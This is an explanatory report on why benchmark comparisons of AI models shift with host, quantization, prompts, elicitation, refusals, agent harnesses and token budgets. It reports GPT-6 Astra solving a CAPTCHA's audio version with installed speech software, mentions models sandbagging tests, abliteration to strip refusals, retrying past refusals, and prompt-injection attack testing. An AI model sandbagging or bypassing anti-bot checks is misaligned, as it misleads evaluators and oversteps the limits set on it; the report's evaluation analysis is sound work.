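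Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers 15 hosts of the model in a November 2026 snapshot. Nine scored within three points of the reference, but scores ranged from 78% of it on Google Vertex to 104% on Amazon Bedrock. Price was a poor guide to scores, since CoreWeave, the cheapest host per task, scored 100%. An evaluator who used the lowest-scoring host would underrate the model by about a fifth on these tests, and could report a gap between it and an equally able closed model.

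Moonshot AI found the same problem with its own models, warning in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) that Kimi K2's performance was inconsistent across hosts. In 2026, alongside Kimi K2.6, it released a wider set of tests that anyone can use to check a host for particular faults. A five-minute test of reading text in images checks whether images reach the model properly. Problems from the 2025 AIME need long answers, which expose memory bugs and damage from quantization that short benchmarks miss. Another test checks whether the model calls tools at the right moments and in the right format. Moonshot AI sells access to its own models, so it gains when customers distrust other hosts, but the figures from Artificial Analysis support its complaint.

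*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) defines a hosted model by its name, provider, interface, context limits, price, speed, reliability and date of measurement. The date matters because a host can change its setup at any time without changing the model's name.

### How CAISI set up GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Three weeks later, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to GPT-5.2's from December 2025. CAISI took several precautions against a false result, each with its own limits.

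CAISI downloaded the model's weights and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service or another host. It therefore knew exactly which settings the model ran with, and no host could change them during testing. However, the results apply to the weights under CAISI's settings, which may differ from what Z.ai's customers get. CAISI warns that tests through outside services could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

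CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in FP8, a compressed version that stores weights as 8-bit numbers, instead of the 16-bit FP16 version. It chose FP8 because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users, judging by a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Artificial Analysis also used FP8 for its reference copy. Testing FP8 gives a realistic picture of the model as most people will use it, but it can't show how FP16 would score, and a government or company with enough hardware could run FP16.

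CAISI also adopted Z.ai's recommended settings for temperature, top-p, context length, output length, system prompt and thinking, and kept the model's earlier reasoning in its context. This avoids the mistakes that Moonshot AI found among its users. But the recommended settings may not be the best possible, because a developer may not have found the best ones or may have tuned its recommendations to the benchmarks it reports results on.

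For the mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai to ask for an explanation, an exact final answer and a confidence score. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. CAISI gives that range for the three benchmarks together, so the third column of the table is based on an assumed drop of 5 to 10 points on each.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 with Z.ai's prompt | GLM-5.2 without it (estimate) | Claude Opus 4.8 |
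|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 98.6% | 89–94% | 97.1% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 95.5% | 86–91% | 97.3% |
| SMT 2025 | 97.8% | 88–93% | 95.7% |

GLM-5.2 beats Opus 4.8 on two of the three tests with the prompt, but would trail on all three without it, by roughly 3 to 12 points. Because the scores are close to the maximum, the change in odds is larger than the change in points suggests. On SMT 2025, GLM-5.2's odds of solving a problem would fall from about 44:1 to between 7:1 and 13:1.

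The prompt might lead the model to reason better, or it might only make the final answer easier for the grader to find, in which case the lower scores understated what the model could already do. CAISI's figures don't separate these explanations.

The other models in the comparison probably did not get Z.ai's prompt. The July mathematics scores for GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro match those CAISI published in May, before GLM-5.2 existed, so CAISI seems to have reused them. Putting the exact answer on a separate line might have helped those models too. A fairer test would try each model with both its own developer's prompt and Z.ai's on a separate set of problems, then use the better prompt for the scored test.

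Finally, CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, on GPQA Diamond and AIME 2026, to rule out setup errors and to confirm that FP8 did not significantly lower performance. Its check of V4 Pro in May had used only GPQA Diamond. Adding AIME made the check stronger, because some faults that show up in long mathematical answers can go unnoticed in short ones. A match on both tests makes it unlikely that CAISI used a badly wrong temperature, a broken chat template or an output limit that cut off the reasoning.

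Reproducing a developer's scores can still miss several kinds of error:

- Small faults can disappear in the noise. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond with a standard error of 2.0 points, so CAISI could easily have missed a fault that cost a point or two.
- Neither benchmark normally involves tools, so a fault in handling tool calls, like the one that lowered some hosts' scores for gpt-oss-120b, would go unnoticed. CAISI's software and cyber benchmarks depend on tool calls.
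- If Z.ai's published scores came from the FP8 version, matching them says nothing about how much FP8 loses against FP16.
- Contamination survives the check. A model that has memorized GPQA Diamond will do equally well on CAISI's servers.

### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator measures and the score the model would reach with the best setup that a given kind of user could find. For dangerous capabilities, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) assumes that user is a motivated bad actor, who might further train the model, improve the prompts or use more computing power on each answer. The paper also notes that there is always some way to get a better result. An evaluator therefore has to decide how much effort to make and report it.

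Let S(A) be the measured score of model A, S*(A) its best achievable score and e(A) = S*(A) − S(A) its elicitation gap. For two models, the measured capability gap is then

S(A) − S(B) = [S*(A) − S*(B)] − [e(A) − e(B)]

If the evaluator falls short by the same amount on both models, the last bracket is zero and the measured gap is correct, even though both scores are too low. Unequal effort creates a false gap. Suppose two models, A and B, could each reach 70%. The evaluator has worked with A for months and gets within 2 points of its best score, but tests B on the day of its release and falls 9 points short. The scores are 68% and 61%, so A appears to lead by 7 points although the two are equally capable.

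As with harnesses, trying more prompts for one model than for another also creates a false gap through luck. Suppose chance moves each score by a standard deviation of two points, and the evaluator tries ten equally good prompts and reports the best score. On average, that score will be about three points too high. It helps to try the same number of prompts for each model, and to choose prompts on one set of tasks and score them on another. CAISI used a similar procedure to test how often attackers could hijack agents running on GLM-5.2 and other models with instructions hidden in emails or documents. For each model, it chose the most effective of 31 public attacks on a development set, then measured that attack's success on a separate test set.

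Researchers have tried to measure how much elicitation can improve results. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues expressed the gains from post-training enhancements, such as better prompts and tools, as the extra training compute that would have brought the same improvement. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR, a research group that tests AI agents, found in 2024 that elicitation affected results on certain agent tasks much more than the model version did. Both findings concern older models. The drop that CAISI measured for GLM-5.2, released in 2026, is a more current example, although it comes from a single prompt on tests that the model had nearly saturated.

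In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trailed closed models by four to seven months, but says that its setup "likely slightly underestimates open weight models' maximum capability" because it did no elicitation specific to them. If the closed models got more of that work, the true lag is shorter than the measured one. AISI doesn't say how much they got, and if they also got none, part of the error cancels. "Slightly" is also a judgement, because AISI would have to do the missing elicitation to measure its effect.

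The choice of host could also have affected the results, since AISI did not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services. Open-weight models also have more room to improve after the test, because anyone can train them further on a particular kind of task, while users of a closed model can do so only as far as its developer allows.

### Refusals and safeguards

Tests of dangerous abilities, such as writing software that exploits security flaws, include requests that developers train their models to refuse. If the grader counts a refusal as a failure, a model that refuses more often scores lower than an equally skilled model that refuses less often. For example, a model that could solve half of the tasks but refuses a random 20% of all tasks scores 40%.

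Refusals come from either model-level safeguards, which the developer trains into the weights, or system-level safeguards outside the model, such as classifiers that scan requests and answers and block some of them. For its capability tests, CAISI used versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview with the system-level safeguards switched off, to measure their maximum capabilities. This also made the comparison with GLM-5.2 more even, because a copy of GLM-5.2 on someone's own servers has no outside classifier unless its owner adds one. CAISI left the model-level safeguards active on every model.

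The resulting gap reflects what the developers have built, which can differ a great deal from their public products. On ExploitBench, where models write exploits for known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. If the public version of Opus 4.8 blocked 44% of these tasks and performed as usual on the rest, its score would fall to GLM-5.2's level. CAISI separately ran ten ExploitBench tasks on the public versions of the models, and GLM-5.2 never refused. So the less capable model might be more useful to an attacker who can use only public products. Someone choosing a model for legitimate security work should also compare the public versions, with their safeguards on. A government that wants to know how advanced a rival's engineering is needs to compare the versions without safeguards.

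Model-level refusals can still distort the comparison. People with a model's weights can edit them to remove its refusals, a technique called abliteration, but CAISI tested no model altered in this way. GLM-5.2's scores may therefore understate what a determined attacker would get from it, though the ten tasks without a refusal suggest that the loss on ExploitBench is small. V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times. Retrying is fair as long as the new attempt replaces the refused one and does not give the model an extra chance to solve the task.

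A model may also deliberately underperform when it detects a test, either because its developer trained it to or because of something it learned in training. Reproducing the developer's published scores would not reveal this, since the model could perform normally on public benchmarks and underperform only on tests of dangerous skills. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* recommends active elicitation partly because a large jump in score after further training would suggest that the model already had the ability. Evaluators can do this training most easily with open-weight models, because they can retrain the weights themselves.

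## Agent harnesses and tool access

An agent may call its model dozens or hundreds of times on a single task. Between calls, the harness determines what the model reads next and executes the model's tool calls. The same harness can help one model much more than another.

### One run, step by step

*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness as a loop that turns the latest feedback from the environment into text, assembles the context, calls the model, executes the proposed actions it allows, saves a record and decides whether to repeat. *Finding the Right Fit* ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in four harnesses (OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI and openJiuwen), and its logs show how a harness's steps can suit one model better than another.

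An agent's context contains the task, the history so far and a description of each tool. PI offers four tools, while DeepSeek Harness offers 26. *Finding the Right Fit* cites work in which agents trained in a minimal harness got sharply worse when their tools changed, so familiar tools are an advantage.

When a model outputs a tool call, the harness parses it, checks its arguments and runs the tool. Kimi K3 often omitted a required argument when calling OpenHands' file editor. It did not make this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

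A run's outcome depends more on what happens after an error than on the error itself. OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action several times. It stopped 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 was resending the faulty edit. PI's shell has no default time limit, so 34 runs hung on a final command that never returned. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limits on more than half of its shell calls in PI, and its best scores on two of the three benchmarks came in PI.

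Kimi K3 made the same mistake in two harnesses on a task to move text within an image. It started an image editor from the command line but left out the instruction to close it. The PI harness waited until the 40-minute deadline, and the run failed. openJiuwen cut the command off after five minutes and reported a timeout. Kimi K3 then worked out the cause and passed after 11 minutes, partly because the stuck command had already written the image.

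A long run can produce more text than a model can read at once. The harness then has to drop old messages or compress them into a summary, a step called compaction. openJiuwen needed compaction in only one of 63 command-line tasks with Kimi K3, so compaction can't explain much of the difference on those tasks, but it made a large difference on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

Harnesses also differ in whether they resume interrupted work. If a model hits its output limit mid-turn, PI ends the run, while openJiuwen prompts the model to continue from its partial reasoning. openJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero. Broken connections to the model's provider cut off turns in 25 of Kimi K3's 62 PI runs on Terminal-Bench 4. The researchers scored these runs as failures and blamed the harness for not recovering, but a reader who sees only the score would attribute the failures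 to the model.

Finally, the harness determines when a run stops. openJiuwen prompts the model to check every requirement before it finishes, but this did not change the result of any paired run that the researchers examined. A simpler prompt to keep working did change one result. GPT-6 Astra met a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors, and asked the user to solve it. Two harnesses ended the run there. openJiuwen told the model to continue, and the model installed speech recognition software, solved the audio version and completed the task. This run scored highest, though a cautious company might prefer that the model stop.

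Zhang and colleagues propose reporting how often each pairing of model and harness finishes normally with a result the grader can use, whether or not it is correct. If two models differ mainly in this rate, much of the gap between them may come from crashes and early stops.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so an agent has to discover the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people need. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gives two sets of results for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games.

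| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results in their columns and come from different effort settings. At maximum effort, the harness changes the score by 35.9 points.

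In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the context management that the model's developer designed. For GPT-6 Astra, the adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

OpenAI had argued for these two features a few weeks earlier, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It found that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. With both features on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while using about a sixth as many output tokens.

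OpenAI argues in a post that evaluators should test models the way it trains them and runs them in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI has a financial interest in this conclusion, because the post also recommends the paid service that provides both features. But ARC Prize's own runs of GPT-6 Astra support the claim that the features have a large effect.

ARC Prize now reports labelled results from both harnesses, which it says measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, which favours no provider and supplies all the information needed to solve each game. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to win under these conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

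The Standard score is a reasonable like-for-like figure for comparing companies, but an identical interface can still disadvantage some models more than others. A model loses any plans it makes in private reasoning unless it also writes them in its notes. This might explain why GPT-6 Astra did better in the Standard harness with reasoning switched off than at low effort, though ARC Prize offers no explanation.

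With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, so a stronger model could barely score higher. Its scores still differ by up to 45 points between effort settings with the Standard harness.

The most misleading gap comes from comparing scores across the two harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Only Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where the gap between the two models was 54.9 points. The mixed comparison inflated it to 92.1 points.

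Other developers' models may also have scored low because they lacked a suitable harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. If both figures came from the same games, GPT-6 Astra's lead of about 32 points in the Standard harness would disappear once each model had a harness that suited it. But an outside company would normally have only the public games, which seem to be easier, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on them and 7.8% on the leaderboard.

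### Separating the model from the harness

Suppose two hypothetical models, Alder and Birch, each attempt the same tasks in a plain harness and in one with more tools and better error recovery.

| | Plain harness | Rich harness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 60% | 62% | 61% |
| Birch | 50% | 68% | 59% |
| Average | 55% | 65% | 60% |

The model effect is a model's average minus the overall average, which is +1 for Alder and −1 for Birch. The harness effect is −5 for the plain harness and +5 for the rich one. If only these two effects mattered, Birch would score 60 − 1 + 5 = 64% in the rich harness. It scores 68%, so the interaction is +4. The interaction is also +4 for Alder in the plain harness, and −4 for the other two combinations.

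The harness effect cancels when one model's score is subtracted from the other's, but the interaction does not:

gap in harness h = difference in model effects + difference in interactions in h

Alder leads by 2 + 8 = 10 points in the plain harness, and Birch leads by 6 in the rich one (2 − 8 = −6). Averaged over the two harnesses, Alder leads by 2 points, but adding a third harness could change that.

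The same arithmetic works on real scores. *Finding the Right Fit* includes the 63 Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that don't need a high-end graphics processor. Each model uses its developer's harness (Claude Code or Codex) in the second-to-last row of the table and its highest-scoring harness in the last row.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1% | 49.2% | Opus 5 by 7.9 |
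| openJiuwen | 41.3% | 54.0% | Astra by 12.7 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9% | 52.4% | Astra by 17.5 |
| PI | 30.2% | 60.3% | Astra by 30.2 |
| Developer's own | 49.2% | 55.6% | Astra by 6.3 |
| Best for each | 57.1% | 60.3% | Astra by 3.2 |

Across OpenHands and PI alone, Astra leads by an average of 11.1 points, but the interaction between model and harness shifts that lead by 19.0 points, up in one harness and down in the other. That shift is larger than both the average lead and the difference between the two harnesses' averages, which is about 8 points.

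These figures are noisy because each pairing attempted each task only once. The standard error of a single gap is about nine points, so Opus 5's lead in OpenHands could easily be chance. The 38-point swing between OpenHands and PI is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real, though somewhat exaggerated because these are the two most extreme of the four harnesses.

The harness also changes the gap between closed and open-weight models. GPT-6 Astra led Kimi K3 by 49 points in PI and by 25 in openJiuwen, mostly because Kimi K3's score rose from 11.1% to 28.6%. The researchers assembled the agent themselves using the openJiuwen framework and added a reminder of the time left, which may have contributed to the gain.

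### How often rankings change

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) was the first large attempt to vary models, harnesses and benchmarks together. It ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. Before that, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models in the same harness. On a web-browsing benchmark, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. The study did not test every combination, so it shows that a harness's effect can depend on the model but gives a poor estimate of how large this interaction typically is.

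*Harness-Bench* ran every combination of its ten models and seven harnesses. On its 274 general tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol beat Kimi K3 in all seven harnesses, but the lead ranged from 1.3 points in Nanobot to 11.6 in Claude Code. GLM-5.3 beat Kimi K3 by 8.7 points in Claude Code but lost to it by 3.4 in Nanobot. For nine of the ten models, scores in the best and worst harnesses differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, partly because of tool compatibility problems.

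Stronger models' results tended to vary less between harnesses in *Harness-Bench*, but *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks in several languages, found the opposite. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 92.3% of its tasks in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while the results of the older GLM-5.1 differed by less than one point across four harnesses.

Some rankings stay the same when the harness changes. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on long AI research tasks. It ran all three in Claude Code, then each in its developer's harness, then all three in the open-source OpenCode. The models ranked in the same order each time. Each model's best score from three attempts changed by at most 0.035 on a scale whose maximum is probably 1, while Kimi's average over the three rose by up to 0.055 outside Claude Code. Taking the best of three attempts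 hides some harness faults, because a crashed run lowers the average but seldom the maximum.

Choosing a separate harness for each model may also improve results less than the large gaps suggest. When *Harness-Bench* chose harnesses on one set of tasks and scored them on another, average scores differed by at most 0.14 points from those with a single harness for every model. However, the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 2.6 points.

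*Agent Evaluation Reliability* reanalysed the results from Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard to find out which claims they support. It defines the reliability of a model ranking, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

reliability = V(M) / [V(M) + V(MT)/n + V(MH)/k + V(e)/(nk)]

V(M) is the variance due to lasting differences between models, V(MT) is the variance due to models suiting particular tasks, V(MH) is the variance due to models suiting particular harnesses, and V(e) is the remaining noise. The evaluator uses n tasks and k harnesses. Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except V(MH)/k. If V(MH) is as large as V(M), reliability with one harness cannot exceed 0.5, however many tasks the evaluator adds. With four harnesses, the limit is 0.8.

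Across the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking models, and from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed pairs of model and harness. On OnlineMind2Web, the least reliable benchmark for ranking models, adding unlimited similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Agent leaderboards are therefore good at showing which complete system did better, but often can't reliably show how much the model contributed.

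### Two differences in CAISI's scores

CAISI runs its agent tests in one simple harness, the ReAct agent that comes with the evaluation software Inspect. In a ReAct agent, the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. CAISI doesn't say how much this harness contributes to the low scores it reports on SWE-bench Verified.

The results of Kapoor and colleagues make the harness a plausible cause. On a small version of the same benchmark, a harness designed for repairing software beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 comparisons. If CAISI's harness lowers every model's score by the same number of points, its gaps are still correct. Nobody has shown that it does, so the 11.8-point gap between GLM-5.2 and the higher-scoring Claude Opus 4.8 could be larger or smaller with another harness.

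The second difference is between two ExploitBench scores for the same model, GLM-5.2. CAISI's report of 8 July 2026 gave it 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9. Fifteen days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave it 24%. Neither document explains the change.

The difference could be due to chance. If the second score has a similar standard error, the difference is about twice what repeated runs would typically produce. A change in the harness could also explain it. For the July report, CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect, tuned its agent to resemble the official one, allowed 300 messages per task and switched on a feature called AutoNudge. The joint assessment does not list its settings.

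Rebuilding a benchmark in new software usually changes scores only a little. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared original and rebuilt versions of many benchmarks, and most pairs of scores differed by no more than about two points. The ScienceAgentBench score, for example, was 33.7% in the original version and 31.8% in the rebuilt one.

The unexplained 2.6-point difference matters when combining results from the two documents. Kimi K3 scored 32% in the joint assessment, 8 points above GLM-5.2. Against GLM-5.2's earlier score, Kimi K3's lead would be 10.6 points, about a third larger.

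### Search, code execution and the internet

Tools can change what a benchmark measures. Humanity's Last Exam tests a model's knowledge and reasoning, but a model with web search can look up some of the facts, and one that can run code can use it to do the calculations. Developers often publish separate scores with and without tools. The difference between one company's score with tools and another's without them doesn't measure the gap between their models.

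Search could shrink the gap between a model that knows more and one that knows less. On HLE-Diamond, Claude Opus 5.5's lead over GPT-6 Astra came entirely from the knowledge questions. If search let both models answer 80% of those correctly, the lead would disappear. If one model searched better, there would be a new gap that measured search ability.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested how well four models followed banking rules in five harnesses, with 156 cases for each combination of model and harness. The model qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four (93.6%) when the harness had a reviewer check its work, and the least compliant (82.1%) when it could read the policy only by searching for it. The evidence that harnesses affected the models differently was suggestive (p = 0.07), but the change in rank is a warning against relying on one harness in an evaluation.

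Code execution can turn a reasoning test into a programming test. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox where the model can write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and patrols, the model wrote a maze solver, then programs for combat and for predicting the patrols' movements. ARC Prize says these results show the combined performance of the model and its tools. The results aren't comparable with its human baseline, because the people it tested had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

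An agent with internet access may find a benchmark's answers online, as happened eight times on one web benchmark that Kapoor and colleagues studied, and the grader then has to detect this. Live websites also change, so two models tested a month apart may face different tasks.

A score credited to one model can depend partly on another. *Finding the Right Fit* reports that when DeepSeek V4 Pro needed to read images in four tasks of one benchmark, its provider passed the images to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every harness on that benchmark had the same 14 tools for operating a computer. Evaluators who compare models should likewise disclose model substitutions, give every harness the same tools, and list each tool beside the score.

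### Choosing the harness

A common harness is the right choice for comparing the models themselves, preferably one whose maker sells neither model. Two or three are better, because testing with only one cannot show whether the gap between the models depends on the harness. The evaluator can then report the average gap and its range. On Terminal-Bench 4, for example, GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5 by an average of 13 points across the four shared harnesses, ranging from a lead of 30 to a deficit of 8.

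Each developer's own harness is the right choice for comparing the products that customers buy, but it is a poor way to measure the most a model can achieve. In *Finding the Right Fit*, the developer's harness was the best available in only two of six comparisons, both for Claude Code, and Codex never gave GPT-6 Astra its highest score. An evaluator who wants to know what a determined user could achieve should also consider outside harnesses and choose between them on separate tasks. For open-weight models, the evaluator could also train the model further. *Finding the Right Fit* cites a method that trains a model inside a given harness, which improved one model by 22.6 points in Codex but by only 0.6 in the harness made for that model.

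Both kinds of test are worth running when others will quote the result as a general claim about who is ahead, as happens with public leaderboards and government assessments. If one model leads by a similar margin in both, the claim doesn't depend on the harness. If the margins differ as much as they did on ARC-AGI-3, the evaluator should publish both results and explain what each one measures.

An evaluator who can't afford to run every task in more than one harness can first run a small trial with two harnesses, all the models and a few dozen tasks. If the gaps between models barely change from one harness to the other, the money is better spent on more tasks, but if they change by more than chance would explain, it should go to more harnesses. Before spending on either, the evaluator should fix faults unrelated to the models by setting a default time limit on commands, resuming turns that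 hit the output limit, and rerunning tasks after a broken connection.

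## Compute budgets in tokens, time and money

A harness also needs a rule for stopping an attempt at a task, usually a budget. The size of that budget can affect which of two models scores higher.

### Performance as a curve

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. Scores on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and Terminal-Bench kept rising well past the usual limits, and newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

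A model therefore has a curve of performance against spending, and a benchmark score is one point on it. On AISI's cyber tasks, each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of points to the success rate, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. If a model scores a at $1 per task and gains b points with each doubling, its score at a spending of x dollars is

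score(x) = a + b · log₂(x)

A score can rise by a fixed number of points per doubling of the budget only over a limited range, since no score can pass 100%. Suppose model A scores 40% at $1 and gains 3 points per doubling. Model B is more capable but its tokens cost more, so it scores 28% at $1 and gains 7 points per doubling.

| Spending per task | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 40% | 28% | A by 12 |
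| $4 | 46% | 42% | A by 4 |
| $8 | 49% | 49% | Tie |
| $20 | 53% | 58% | B by 5 |
| $64 | 58% | 70% | B by 12 |

The curves cross at $8. Reaching 42% costs about $1.60 with A and $4 with B, but reaching 55% costs $32 with A and about $14.50 with B.

Whether open-weight or closed models were ahead on GPQA Diamond in November 2025 depended on how much the buyer would spend. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) plotted models' scores on the benchmark against the cost of running it. Open-weight models offered most of the best value at low and middling costs, while closed models mostly held the highest scores.

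Token limits also rule out the longest tasks first. AISI found that an agent needs about five to ten times as many tokens for a task that would take a skilled person ten times as long. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

Capability gaps tend to widen as budgets grow. AISI estimates the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 hours for the frontier. The gap grew from just over an hour to ten hours, but the ratio hardly changed, rising from 3 to 3.5 based on rounded figures.

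A larger budget doesn't always change the comparison. When AISI measured how far open-weight models trailed on its cyber tasks, it raised the limit by the same factor of twenty and used a larger set of tasks. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still matched the same closed models as before.

### Four ways to set the limit

Giving every model the same number of tokens is the simplest rule to apply. It favours models that reason briefly and models that are large and expensive, because a token counts the same whatever it costs to produce. It can also remove the advantage developers give their own models by running them with more tokens. The commentator thezvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that Moonshot AI ran all of Kimi K3's published benchmarks at maximum effort, typically with far more tokens than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol use in similar tests.

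Giving each model the same amount of money favours cheap models, because they get more tokens. By AISI's estimates, one 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs as much as about 70 with V4 Pro. But the listed price of a token is a poor guide to the cost of a task. Kimi K3's tokens were modestly cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet Artificial Analysis figures quoted by Willison put the cost per task at $0.94 for Kimi K3 and $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

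Giving every model the same amount of time favours whichever runs on the fastest servers. At 62 tokens a second, the speed listed for Kimi K3 at its launch, a model can write about 220,000 tokens an hour. On a server twice as fast, the same model would write twice as many without being any better. Time limits suit work with a real deadline, such as responding to a network break-in. An evaluator can also combine limits. In METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* (2025), each agent had a budget of both time and tokens.

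The remaining option is to keep spending until the score stops rising. This favours models that can make good use of a long run, which are usually the newest, and it comes closest to what a well-funded user could achieve. It is also the most expensive option, and it needs a stopping rule, such as stopping when doubling the budget adds less than one point. A score that grows steadily with each doubling never levels off by itself. A curve can also flatten for reasons unrelated to the model, including caps on turns, timeouts and poor context management, according to McFadyen and colleagues.

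### Weighted tokens and cached tokens

A token limit's meaning depends on which tokens count toward it. At every step the harness sends the model the conversation so far, so the model repeatedly rereads the early parts. Providers cache the processed text and charge less for rereading it. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that Kimi K3's price was $3.00 per million tokens of new input and $0.30 per million tokens read from the cache.

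Suppose that each step adds d tokens to the context and that a run takes n steps. The model then reads

d + 2d + … + nd = d · n(n + 1)/2

tokens in total. With 2,000 tokens per step and 50 steps, that is 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. If the model had produced the same 100,000 tokens in ten steps of 10,000, it would have read 550,000. A limit that counts every re-read token at full value therefore favours models that take a few large steps.

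A weighted count is a compromise. It multiplies each kind of token by a weight before adding them up:

W = w(new) · new input + w(cached) · cached input + w(out) · output

CAISI sets its limits for agents in weighted tokens, a unit it defines in an appendix to its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When it compared V4 Pro with other models, it allowed each model 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and 1 million per task on two longer benchmarks: PortBench, where models rewrite command-line tools in another programming language, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking challenges.

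Converting a limit on weighted tokens into ordinary tokens requires knowing the weights. Dubach's *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code* gives the counts for one web design session, in which the model read 13.64 million tokens, 12.95 million of them from the cache, and wrote 82,307. The unweighted total is 13.7 million tokens. Weighted in proportion to Kimi K3's prices (1 for new input, 0.1 for cached input, 5 for output), the total is 2.4 million, and weighted in proportion to V4 Pro's prices, it is just under 1 million.

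A dispute over the cyber test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 centred on cached tokens. UK AISI and CAISI allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at The Last Ones. Critics objected that this limit counts text re-read from the cache, which makes it comparable to about 5 million tokens in other evaluations. They suspected that Kimi K3, which uses many tokens, had run out before reaching its best result.

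The institutes did not state in their assessment whether cached tokens count toward the limit, but other evidence from AISI suggests that they do. McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, give the same 100-million-token limit for the same test and define it as covering all input, output and reasoning tokens. The price of a run also suggests that cached tokens count. AISI estimated that 100 million tokens on this test cost $1.19 with V4 Pro. At the prices CAISI listed in May, 100 million new input tokens would have cost $174, and 100 million cached tokens $1.45. DeepSeek's prices may have fallen in between, but a run could only be this cheap if nearly all the tokens came from the cache.

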